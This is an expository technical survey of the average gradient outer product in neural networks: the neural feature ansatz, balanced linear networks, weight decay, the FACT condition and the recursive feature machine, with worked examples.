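*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-layer ReLU network with at least four units can represent a linear function in infinitely many ways. All of them have the same EGOP, so the EGOP doesn't determine how the hidden units are arranged. All of them also fit perfectly and have zero gradient, so SGD started at any of them would stay there. But the paper proves that SGD from sufficiently small starting weights,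 with normally distributed inputs and no weight decay, brings every unit's input weights close to the target direction or its opposite. W₁ then has nearly rank one, like the AGOP. A low-rank AGOP doesn't imply a low-rank W₁ for networks in general, but in this setting the implication holds approximately for networks trained from small starting weights.

Weight decay and depth can lower the rank of the function as well as that of the weights. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, call the rank of a function's EGOP its index rank. They add linear layers in front of a two-layer ReLU network. Among the networks with L layers that fit the training data exactly, they consider the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The number of directions in which its root-mean-square response exceeds a threshold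 τ is at most

(I/τ)^(2/L)

where I measures how costly it is for a two-layer network to fit the data using a single direction. If I/τ is 100, the bound is 100 directions for two layers, 10 for four and 3 for eight. The theorem assumes that training finds the best solution. In their experiments, ordinary training with SGD and weight decay also gave functions of low effective index rank when the network had extra linear layers.

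### What the AGOP can miss

The AGOP measures how a function responds to very small changes in its input, which can differ greatly from how it responds to large ones. Consider f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂). The sine term is never larger than 0.01 in size, but its derivative reaches 10. Over a wide range of inputs, the AGOP's diagonal entries are about 50 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, so its top eigenvector points along x₂, which barely affects the output. The bound of Constantine and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it shows that directions with small eigenvalues are safe to drop but not that those with large eigenvalues are important.

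A finite sample can also miss a direction. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.01, and is flat elsewhere. If x₁ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the EGOP's entry for x₁ is 50. But there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 random data points all fall outside the slope, in which case the AGOP is zero. Constantine and colleagues warn about functions like this, which vary only in a small part of the input space.

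Averaging removes information about which directions the model depends on at each data point. A model with the gradient (1, 0) on half of the data and (0, 1) on the other half has the AGOP diag(0.5, 0.5). A model with the gradient (1, 1)/√2 on one half and (1, −1)/√2 on the other has the same AGOP, although it responds to both input coordinates at every data point and the first model responds to only one.

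The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the inputs. Measuring x₂ in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger and the derivative with respect to it 100 times smaller, so the AGOP in the earlier example changes from diag(9, 4, 0) to diag(9, 0.0004, 0). Its exact rank is still two, but its effective rank is now close to one, even though the function's output for each object is unchanged. Comparing eigenvalues therefore makes sense only after putting the inputs on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation.

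A coordinate that is zero in every training example causes a related problem. Without weight decay, its first-layer weights keep their random starting values, so the model's output still changes when the coordinate changes. The AGOP includes this sensitivity, even though the coordinate has no effect on predictions for data where it is zero.

The AGOP doesn't show a feature that the first layer passes on but the later layers don't use. A new output layer trained on the same hidden units could still use it. Detecting such features requires training a new output layer or examining the weights.

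The AGOP's leading directions can also be right even when the network uses them poorly. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) trained networks to imitate a teacher network, using fixed output weights and an exact version of the Muon optimiser. The loss oscillated for thousands of steps without lasting improvement, while the leading directions of the AGOP stayed aligned with the teacher's or kept moving towards them. Much of the weights' squared norm could still lie in other directions. For six of the networks, Kumar restricted the hidden weights to the AGOP's leading directions and refitted the output weights, which reduced the training loss by a factor of about 5 to 11. This shows that the directions are useful for prediction, but not that the output weights alone kept the loss high, because the restriction also changes the hidden features.

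## Why weight changes come to match the average gradient outer product

The formula AGOP = W₁ᵀKW₁ relates the network's response to the weights through the matrix K. For arbitrary weights, K could suppress a direction that the layer amplifies strongly, or enlarge one that the layer shrinks almost to zero. This seems to happen much less than it could in trained networks, where the directions in which the weights have changed are often close to the directions to which the output responds.

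The matrix WᵀW, called the neural feature matrix (NFM), describes what a layer amplifies. For a unit vector z, zᵀWᵀWz is the squared length of Wz, just as zᵀAGOPz is the mean squared slope of the output along z. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that in every layer of a trained network, the NFM is proportional to the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. They call this the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being a working assumption. Later versions allow a power α:

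WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α

Raising the AGOP to the power α keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to the power α. The 2022 version of the ansatz has α = 1. According to Tansley and colleagues, the version published in *Science* in 2024 proposes α = 1/2.

### How close the match is

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tabular classification tasks. They then computed the correlation between the entries of the two matrices in each layer, and the median was above 0.85.

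Before computing the NFM, however, they subtracted the starting weights W₀, so they compared the AGOP with ΔWᵀΔW, where ΔW is the total change in the weights, rather than with WᵀW. This makes almost no difference in the first layer, because its starting weights were only about 0.0001 in size. It can matter in deeper layers, because W₀ contributes a term to WᵀW that is unrelated to the task. The tabular results therefore support a narrower claim than the ansatz, namely that the weights changed mainly in the directions to which the trained network responds.

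They made the same subtraction for six image tasks, using layers of 64 units. Five tasks used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, and the sixth used photographs of house numbers. The table gives the correlations for three of the six.

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.774 |
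| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.595 |

On all five face tasks, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. The match in deeper layers was less reliable. With other activation functions, the Adam optimiser and ordinary starting weights, the median correlation on the tabular tasks was still above 0.65 in every layer. Correlations were higher with narrower layers and smaller starting weights, both of which make the weights move further relative to their starting values.

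A high correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP is weaker evidence for the ansatz if a single direction dominates. Suppose the starting weights are negligible and ΔW has rank one, so that W = uvᵀ. Then WᵀW = ‖u‖²vvᵀ and AGOP = (uᵀKu)vvᵀ. Unless uᵀKu is zero, the two matrices are proportional whatever K is, so the ansatz is a substantial claim only when several directions matter. The simplest proofs by Radhakrishnan and colleagues cover the rank-one case. If a first layer starts at zero and trains on one example x, with the later layers frozen, every update is a column vector times xᵀ, so the weights always have rank one. They also have rank one after a single step on any number of examples.

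### The exact case: linear networks

Fitting the data well isn't enough to make a network's weights match the average gradient outer product. Tsikouras and colleagues constructed ReLU networks that all fit the data exactly and share the same gradient outer product, but have different first-layer weights. Any explanation of the match therefore has to come from how the network is trained. For linear networks, that explanation is exact.

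Take a network W₂W₁x, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Under gradient flow,

W₁′ = −W₂ᵀG, W₂′ = −GW₁ᵀ

Multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives the same matrix:

W₁′W₁ᵀ = −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂′

Adding each side to its own transpose turns the left side into the derivative of W₁W₁ᵀ and the right side into the derivative of W₂ᵀW₂. The difference between these two matrices therefore stays constant. If they start equal, they stay equal, like the weights b and c in the earlier example of staged learning. Layers with W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ are called balanced. In balanced layers, the second layer amplifies each direction as much as the first does.

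The AGOP of this linear network is (W₂W₁)ᵀW₂W₁. For balanced layers,

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

With three layers, the same substitution works from the output inwards:

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)W₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)³

Each further layer adds one to the power. Tansley and colleagues thus prove that a balanced linear network with L layers satisfies

W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

at every moment of gradient flow. The exponent depends on depth, so no single value of α can be right for all networks. For example, if a two-layer network multiplies two perpendicular directions by 4 and 1, the AGOP has eigenvalues 16 and 1, and the NFM has 4 and 1.

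### How weight decay balances the layers

Random starting weights are not balanced. In a network with one output, the last layer has only one row, so the weights can be balanced only if every layer starts with rank one. Without weight decay, the imbalance keeps its initial size throughout training. If the starting weights are small, the imbalance is small too, and it may become unimportant as the weights grow.

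Weight decay removes the imbalance itself. It adds −λW to the derivative of each weight matrix. Let D = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. The contributions of the loss to D still cancel, and what remains is

D′ = −2λD, so D(t) = e^(−2λt)D(0)

The same holds for every pair of neighbouring layers. Tansley and colleagues prove that the gap between the AGOP and (W₁ᵀW₁)^L therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt). Their bound on the gap between AGOP^(1/L) and the NFM shrinks more slowly, as e^(−2λt/L). This fits their experiments, in which deeper networks took longer to reach a match.

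The formula also predicts how much decay a training run needs. In one of their experiments, networks with five linear layers and a final ReLU layer learned a function of two directions in a 20-dimensional input. Training made 60,000 passes through 2,048 examples in batches of 64, or 1.92 million steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, this gives a time t of 192. Momentum of 0.9 makes each step about ten times as effective, which raises t to about 1,920. The table compares the share of the imbalance that should remain, e^(−2λt), with the measured match, which is the cosine similarity between the NFM and AGOP^(1/5) for the linear layers. This similarity equals one if the two matrices are proportional.

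| Weight decay λ | Imbalance left, SGD | Match, SGD | Imbalance left, momentum | Match, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.6% | 0.92 | 96% | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 0.92 | 68% | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 68% | 0.95 | 2% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

The match becomes nearly perfect in exactly the runs where the imbalance should have almost disappeared, even though the proof assumes gradient flow and the experiments used minibatches.

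A similarity of 0.92 is unimpressive here, because Tansley and colleagues measured 0.915 before any training in a five-layer example with random starting weights. Random weights make both the NFM and the AGOP resemble multiples of the identity, and taking the fifth root of the AGOP evens out its eigenvalues further. Cosine similarity is also not very sensitive to the exponent. In the example where the AGOP has eigenvalues 16 and 1 and the NFM has 4 and 1, the similarity is already 0.98 without taking the square root. Tansley and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they varied α. The similarity peaked at α = 1/L for balanced starts, and for unbalanced starts with enough weight decay.

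Too much decay also produces balance, but that balance isn't useful. With a target built from bell-shaped functions and λ = 0.01, the weights shrank towards zero and the networks learned nothing.

### Why the proof doesn't carry over

Most of the conservation law fails in nonlinear networks. For networks without biases whose activation functions behave like the ReLU under rescaling, gradient flow still preserves the squared size of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. These differences are the diagonal entries of D. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the full matrix need not stay constant. The off-diagonal entries, which depend on how the weights of different units overlap, can change, and the proof for linear networks relies on these entries staying constant too.

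Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a theorem for deep ReLU networks with normally distributed inputs. It assumes that the later layers are random and extremely wide, averages over the output weights, and treats the weights in the gradient calculation as fresh random copies. The averaged AGOP is then proportional to W₁ᵀW₁. But this is true for any first layer, trained or not, because the random later layers respond equally to all its units on average. In effect, the assumptions make K a multiple of the identity, and the proportionality follows immediately.

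### Alignment between the weights and K

K is far from the identity in trained networks. Beaglehole and colleagues examined the network described earlier that learned x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁. It had 32 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The standard deviation of K's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, about what it would be if three or four of the 128 eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero. Yet the cosine similarity between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.93.

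Both facts can hold if K favours the output directions that the layer already uses. Write the weights as W = Σσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with input directions v and output directions u. The NFM is then

WᵀW = Σ σᵢ²vᵢvᵢᵀ

It contains no u's, but WᵀKW does depend on them. If every uᵢ is an eigenvector of K, with eigenvalue κᵢ, then

WᵀKW = Σ σᵢ²κᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

The two matrices then have the same eigenvectors. They are proportional if all the κ's in use are equal, and one is proportional to a power of the other if κᵢ is proportional to a power of σᵢ. The second case occurs in balanced linear networks, where K = (W₁W₁ᵀ)^(L−1).

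To test whether this alignment produces the match, Beaglehole and colleagues replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. On the polynomial task, the cosine similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.53. In the same test on a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, the correlation between the diagonals of the two matrices fell from 0.91 to 0.04. Neither matrix can have negative eigenvalues, so their cosine similarity can't be negative and is usually well above zero even for unrelated matrices. The 0.53 on the polynomial task therefore doesn't mean that half of the match survived.

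The directions can align without the sizes being proportional, because the κ's may differ. In the ReLU networks that Kumar trained to imitate a teacher, between 83 and 90 per cent of the AGOP's trace lay in the teacher's directions, but only 29 to 50 per cent of the squared weights did. If the NFM were proportional to the AGOP itself, the two shares would be equal. Raising the AGOP to a power below one would narrow the gap, because the smaller eigenvalues would count for more, but Kumar did not test this.

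### The first moments of training

To find out how the alignment arises, Beaglehole and colleagues separate the starting weights from the change. Substituting W = W₀ + ΔW gives

WᵀW = ΔWᵀΔW + W₀ᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW₀ + W₀ᵀW₀

and the AGOP splits in the same way, with K in the middle of each term. They call ΔWᵀΔW the centred NFM and ΔWᵀKΔW the centred AGOP. Both are zero when training begins. If the weights move far enough, these terms come to dominate the full matrices.

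The early behaviour of the centred matrices follows from the outer products in the gradient. For example i, let xᵢ be the input to the layer, gᵢ the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output, and rᵢ the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. After a short time t,

ΔW ≈ −t Σᵢ rᵢgᵢxᵢᵀ

Now let Γ be the n×n matrix with entries gᵢᵀgⱼ. This is a kernel matrix, which records how similar the later layers' responses are on each pair of examples. With the inputs as the columns of X and the r's on the diagonal of a matrix R, the centred NFM is approximately

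t²XRΓRXᵀ

The centred AGOP has an extra K between the two copies of ΔW. Since K is the average of gₗgₗᵀ over the data, gᵢᵀKgⱼ equals the corresponding entry of Γ² divided by n. So the centred AGOP is approximately

(t²/n)XRΓ²RXᵀ

These expressions correspond to the second time derivatives of the two matrices, which are the first nonzero ones. Apart from a constant, they differ only by one extra power of Γ. The extra power arises because gradient descent uses the later layers' gradients to compute the weight update, and those gradients appear again in K when one measures the network's response.

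Γ and Γ² have the same eigenvectors, so the two expressions are often similar. For example, if there are two perpendicular inputs of length one, r₁ = r₂ = 1, and Γ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then the centred matrices are proportional to Γ and Γ², where Γ² has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.98. If all nonzero eigenvalues of Γ are equal, the match is exact.

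The match isn't guaranteed, because X and R also affect the result. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a dataset where it fails by including many examples with labels close to zero. When the network's initial output is zero, these examples have r close to zero and hardly move the weights, but they still enter the AGOP through the extra Γ, which sums over all the examples. The early match on these data was about as poor as the theory predicted.

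The early match is provably perfect in one setting, in the limit of large input dimension d. The inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the network has one hidden layer of infinite width, an initial output of zero and a sufficiently smooth kernel. The number of examples must grow faster than d, by a logarithmic factor, but more slowly than d². As d grows, the correlation between the second derivatives of the two centred matrices tends to one.

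The proof shows why this result is narrower than it sounds. Under these conditions, the largest part of Γ is a constant matrix, meaning that the later layers respond in nearly the same way to every example. Replacing Γ with a constant matrix turns both centred matrices into multiples of

(Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ)(Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ)ᵀ

This has rank one. Its direction is the one along which the inputs correlate with the labels, which is also the task-dependent direction Sonthalia and colleagues found in the gradient. The theorem therefore proves a match in a case where any rank-one change would match. It also requires the labels to correlate with some direction of the input. The target x₁x₂ + … + x₅x₁ has no such direction when the inputs are independent and normally distributed, so the theorem doesn't cover the task on which Beaglehole and colleagues tested the alignment.

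The evidence for the rest of training is experimental. Researchers measured the match in fully connected networks on six image data sets, in the image classifier VGG-11 and in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare. All the networks started from large weights. The centred matrices consistently matched more closely than the full ones, especially early in training and in deeper layers. As the weights moved away from their starting values, the full matrices usually came to match as closely as the centred ones.

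To test whether K adapts to the starting weights instead, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a small network and measured the similarity between W₀ᵀW₀ and the part of the AGOP that comes from W₀ and the change in the later layers' gradients. This similarity fell during training, so at least early on, the weights adjust to K more than K adjusts to the weights. Later changes in K also contribute, but the early-time theory doesn't describe them. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) instead derives a condition for networks that have finished training with weight decay.

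### Forcing a layer to move

If the starting weights are what spoils the match, making a layer move further should improve it. Beaglehole and colleagues tested this with a rule they call speed-limited optimisation. In layer ℓ, each step is

W ← W − ηC_ℓ ∇L/‖∇L‖

Dividing by the size of the gradient gives every step in a layer the same length, ηC_ℓ, however small the loss becomes. The weights of a layer with a large C_ℓ therefore keep changing substantially, and their initial values make up a shrinking share of the total.

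They used C = 500 for the first layer and 0.002 for the others on the task with five relevant inputs. With ordinary training from large starting weights, the NFM stayed close to the identity, and the AGOP only faintly showed the five inputs. With the speed limits, the NFM and the AGOP became nearly proportional for every starting scale between 0.001 and 1. Both were also closer to the true EGOP, so the learned features were better.

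Another experiment, with three hidden layers and three relevant inputs, gave the highest learning speed at each step to the layer with the poorest match. All the layers finished with the same close match, closer than that of the best layer under ordinary training, and the test loss was lower.

These results support the idea that movement away from the starting weights produces the match, but they don't isolate that effect. Beaglehole and colleagues note that when the first layer moves 250,000 times faster than the others, K also stays almost constant during that movement, which makes it much easier to align with. The lower test loss also doesn't show that the match itself helps prediction, since the match and the lower loss could both result from learning the right input directions.

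### One set of directions

If the ansatz holds for the first layer, W₁ has the same rank as the AGOP, so it is low-rank whenever the AGOP is. If the starting weights are negligible, the same is true of the total change ΔW. The input directions of the update subspace are then the directions to which the function responds. One can find them from the model's gradients with respect to its input, without access to its weights, but one cannot find the output directions, the u's, this way.

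The weights and the AGOP can have the same rank but different effective ranks. In the two-layer example, the AGOP's eigenvalues are 16 and 1, while W₁ has singular values 2 and 1, so the weights have a higher effective rank even though both matrices describe the same two directions. The difference grows with depth, because the singular values of W₁ are the AGOP's eigenvalues raised to the power 1/(2L). A network's response can therefore look much more concentrated than its weights do, even when the match is perfect.

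Tansley and colleagues looked for the shared low rank in ordinary ReLU networks with two to five layers, trained on a target that depended on five of 20 input directions. After training with weight decay and momentum, the singular values of the first layer reflected the target's rank at every depth tested. The pattern was clearer with 8,192 training examples than with 2,048, presumably because the networks had learned the target better.

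## When the match fails, and an exact condition that replaces it

Two ReLU units are enough to break the neural feature ansatz, the conjecture that WᵀW is proportional to a power of the AGOP. Tansley and colleagues consider the target

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

with the data spread equally over the four quadrants of the plane. The slope of this function changes along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and the slope of a ReLU unit without a bias changes only where its weighted input is zero. A two-unit network can therefore fit the function exactly only if each unit responds to one coordinate. With input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1, W is the identity, and so is WᵀW.

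The gradient has a 1 for each positive coordinate and a 0 for each negative one. (The paper misprints the condition as x > 1.) The four quadrants give the gradients (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the AGOP is one quarter of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). They stay unequal when raised to any positive power, so no positive power of the AGOP matches the identity, whose eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling the units doesn't produce a match either. Doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight doesn't change the function, and WᵀW stays diagonal, but every positive power of the AGOP has nonzero off-diagonal entries.

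Those entries come from the quadrant where both units are active. WᵀW sums the units' separate contributions, so it contains no information about which units are active together. Better training can't fix this, because every exact fit by this network violates the ansatz.

The failure is mild, though. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89, or 0.97 after taking the square root of the AGOP. The weights show that the function depends on both coordinates, but not that it responds most strongly when both change together.

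### Extra units

A wider network that computes the same function can satisfy the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues add a third unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero, so it has no effect on the output. WᵀW then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is exactly four times the AGOP. Weight decay penalises such a unit because the unit adds to the squared weights without reducing the error.

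Extra units can also create a much worse mismatch. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that four or more ReLU units can represent a linear function exactly with every unit's input weights at any chosen angle below 90 degrees from the relevant direction or its opposite. Suppose four units form two opposite pairs, each 80 degrees away, so that their sideways contributions cancel. About 97 per cent of the squared input weights then lie along a direction that has no effect on the output. Even with balanced layers, however, the squared weights in this arrangement add up to 5.8 times the minimum, which only aligned units achieve, so weight decay favours alignment. SGD from small starting weights produces alignment even without decay.

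*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* replaces the power law with the weaker condition that WᵀW and the AGOP share eigenvectors. The two-unit example meets this condition when W is the identity, because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. Doubling the first unit's input weights and halving its output weight changes WᵀW to diag(4, 1), and the condition fails. So even the weaker condition depends on both the function and how the weights are scaled. In the paper's experiments, wider networks came closer to meeting it.

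None of these conditions guarantees good predictions. Tansley and colleagues point out that a model can predict badly even if its AGOP matches the target's perfectly, since adding 100 to every output of a perfect model leaves its AGOP unchanged. A model can also predict well without that match if it leaves out a tiny, rapid oscillation like the sine term in the earlier example, which dominates the target's AGOP but barely affects the target's value.

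### An exact formula at convergence

With weight decay, there is a formula for WᵀW that holds exactly once training has converged. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (FACT) derives it in a few lines. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For example i, let hᵢ be the input to a layer with weights W, and δᵢ the backward signal at its output. At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss and the weight decay cancel:

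λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Now multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, ∇_hℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ∇_hℓᵢ hᵢᵀ

The right-hand side is the FACT matrix. The formula holds for any weight matrix that multiplies the input to its layer, at any depth and with any differentiable activation function, and it has no exponent to choose. Multiplying by Wᵀ on the right instead gives a similar formula for WWᵀ, which contains the output directions that can't be recovered from the AGOP.

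For a unit vector z, the formula gives

‖Wz‖² = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇_hℓᵢᵀz)(hᵢᵀz)

The sum is the rate at which the loss would change as the inputs' components along z grew. A converged layer therefore amplifies a direction strongly if amplifying it further would lower the loss, and weight decay prevents that further amplification.

A model with one weight illustrates the formula and its main limitation, which is that it can fail before training converges. The model is wx, with a single example x = 1, a target of 1, the loss ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1. Training converges to w = 0.909. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is then (w − 1)w = −0.083, and dividing by −0.1 gives 0.83, which is w². Earlier in training, at w = 0.5, the same calculation gives 2.5, which is ten times w².

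The formula also can't predict which features a network will learn, because computing the loss gradients requires the trained weights. It is a consistency condition that many solutions satisfy.

### Rare inputs

The AGOP and the weights can point to entirely different inputs. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* constructs an example with the target

y = t x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

where t is a small positive number. Nearly every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, each coordinate is instead drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. The network has two layers, and its units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

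The target's gradient is (tx₂, tx₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (t, t, 0, 0) at the common example. Because x₃ and x₄ are both zero there, a small change in either one alone has no effect. The AGOP of a network that has learned the target is therefore concentrated on x₁ and x₂. For t = 0.02 and p = 0.00001, these two coordinates account for 96 per cent of its trace.

The weights must also fit the rare examples, which requires computing x₃x₄ with a coefficient 50 times that of x₁x₂. Each term comes from an output weight multiplied by two input weights, so the smallest weights that produce a coefficient c grow like c^(1/3), and their squares like c^(2/3). In an exact fit with the smallest possible weights, the squared input weights for x₃ and x₄ are therefore about 14 times those for x₁ and x₂, and make up 93 per cent of the total. Weight decay, which produces the match in linear networks, causes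 the mismatch here by keeping the weights for x₁ and x₂ small.

By the theorem, for any power of the AGOP, suitable values of t, p and λ make the cosine similarity between that power and WᵀW arbitrarily small at the minimum of the regularised loss. In a numerical check, a network of ten units was trained for a million steps of Adam with the values of t and p above and λ = 0.00001. The FACT matrix reached a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW, while the AGOP's stayed below 0.068.

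The AGOP is accurate in this example, since the output responds mostly to x₁ and x₂ on nearly all the data. Averaged over only the rare examples, the AGOP of an exact fit would lie almost entirely in x₃ and x₄, and its cosine similarity to the smallest possible weights would be about 0.86. The mismatch arises because the AGOP counts each response in proportion to how often the relevant inputs occur, whereas a network needs the same weights to compute x₃x₄ however rare those inputs are.

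### Loss gradients instead of output gradients

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose another replacement for the ansatz:

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇_hℓᵢ ∇_hℓᵢᵀ

This is the AGOP with the gradient of the loss in place of the gradient of the output. For a single output and squared-error loss, it weights each example's contribution to the AGOP by that example's squared error.

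They object that the ordinary AGOP depends on the units of the outputs. A model with outputs x₁ and x₂ has the identity matrix as its AGOP. Expressing the second output in units ten times smaller turns it into 10x₂ and the AGOP into diag(1, 100). If the loss function converts the units back, the training problem, the loss gradients and the weights inside the network don't change, so WᵀW can't be proportional to a power of both AGOPs.

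Ziyin and colleagues derive their relation for the end of training, when the noise of SGD enlarges the weights as much as weight decay shrinks them. They assume that both W and WᵀW have stopped changing on average. Together these assumptions imply that individual updates no longer vary, but Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in every direction, especially in early layers. In their six-layer fully connected network, the relation held well when weight decay was strong.

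This version should also handle the rare-inputs example better than the AGOP does. Weight decay leaves larger errors on the rare examples, because reducing those errors barely lowers the average loss. Weighting by squared error therefore shifts the emphasis to x₃ and x₄, where most of the squared weights are.

### Ordinary data

On ordinary data, the three matrices are much harder to tell apart. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *FACT*, the conference version of the theorem's paper. They trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers and a weight decay of 0.0001 until the loss on a batch fell to 0.001. The FACT matrix then generally correlated more strongly with WᵀW than the square root of the AGOP or the loss-gradient matrix did.

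This comparison favours FACT in two ways. At a stationary point the FACT formula is an identity, so a high correlation mainly shows that training has nearly converged. The comparison also fixed the AGOP's exponent at 1/2, although the best exponent for linear networks falls with depth. When the same researchers trained linear networks to convergence, AGOP^(1/L) matched WᵀW closely at every depth L they tested. FACT had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 without any adjustment for depth.

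Before convergence, FACT matches WᵀW poorly. In the CIFAR-10 networks, its correlation with WᵀW was low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly 1. The AGOP is therefore more useful for studying how features develop, especially because it matches the change in the weights even early in training.

A calculation for kernel methods helps explain why FACT and the AGOP usually agree. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with every training example. Suppose it measures similarity by a function k(xᵀMx′), where the matrix M plays the role of WᵀW, and let αᵢ be the coefficient of example i in the prediction. Both the AGOP and the product FACT·M then have the form

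Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ (Mxᵢ)(Mxⱼ)ᵀ

and differ only in the factor sᵢⱼ. For FACT·M, it is k′(xᵢᵀMxⱼ), which measures how similar examples i and j are to each other. For the AGOP, it is the average of k′(xₗᵀMxᵢ)k′(xₗᵀMxⱼ) over all training examples l, which measures how far i and j resemble the same examples. In a model trained on addition modulo 61, the two factors were nearly proportional across 1,000 pairs, with a straight line explaining 98.7 per cent of the variation.

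If the factors are proportional, so are the AGOP and FACT·M. At convergence FACT equals M, so the AGOP is proportional to M², which is the ansatz with an exponent of 1/2. This reasoning fails in the rare-inputs example because almost every training example l is a copy of (1, 1, 0, 0). Two rare examples can be similar to each other without resembling (1, 1, 0, 0), and they then have little weight in the AGOP.

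### When the weights are enough

In any ordinary layered network, if the first layer maps a direction to zero, the AGOP is zero in that direction too. We can infer more from the weights in some settings: the whole AGOP in balanced linear networks, and its leading direction in the setting that Tsikouras and colleagues study.

For other networks, the first-layer weights indicate the leading directions reasonably well if training started from small weights, ran to convergence with weight decay, and used data without rare but important cases. The weights don't reliably show how strongly the network responds to each direction, because the right exponent is unknown and a single exponent may not exist.

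The AGOP has to be computed when those strengths matter, when the starting weights were large and have decayed little, and for deeper layers, where the match is less reliable. It also has to be computed for any data that differ from the training data, because it changes with the data while the weights stay fixed. FACT can't replace this computation, because it gives WᵀW, which can already be calculated from the weights. The AGOP takes little compute for a model with few outputs, since it needs one backward pass per output for each example.

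## Learning features from the gradient outer product without gradient descent

If the AGOP captures how networks learn features, a method that doesn't use gradient descent should be able to learn the same features from the AGOP alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), in 2022. It adds the AGOP to kernel regression, an older technique that can fit complicated functions but can't learn features by itself.

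### The algorithm

For a new input x, kernel regression predicts the label

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

The kernel K is a fixed measure of the similarity between two inputs, and solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients α. A ridge penalty keeps the coefficients small but makes the fit less exact. With the Laplace kernel, similarity falls exponentially with the distance between two inputs. This distance weights all directions equally, so a difference in an irrelevant coordinate reduces the similarity as much as an equal difference in a relevant one.

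The RFM uses an adjustable distance instead:

‖x − x′‖_M = √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))

M, the counterpart of a network's WᵀW, starts as the identity, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Fit kernel regression with the current M.
2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function on the training inputs.
3. Replace M with the AGOP raised to a power s.

The 2022 version uses s = 1, and later versions often use s = 1/2. Changing M has the same effect as multiplying every input by M^(1/2) and keeping the original kernel. The only gradients the algorithm computes are those of the fitted function with respect to its inputs.

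### One iteration, worked through

Take 100 inputs, each independently 1 or −1, and the target y = x₁x₂. There are 1,000 training examples. The calculation is simplest with the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)² and a very strong ridge penalty, which makes the coefficients proportional to the labels. Apart from a constant factor, the first fit is then

f(x) = xᵀAx

where A_jk is the average of y·x_j·x_k over the training examples. The entry A₁₂ is exactly 1, because x₁x₂ multiplied by itself is always 1. The same is true of its mirror image A₂₁. Every other entry is an average of 1,000 random signs, with a typical size of about 0.03.

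The gradient of f is 2Ax, so the AGOP over all possible inputs is 4A². Its diagonal entry for input j is four times the sum of the squared entries in row j of A. On average, this is about 4.4 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.4 for each of the 98 unused inputs. f depends on the unused inputs only because of chance correlations in the sample, which shrink as the number of examples grows.

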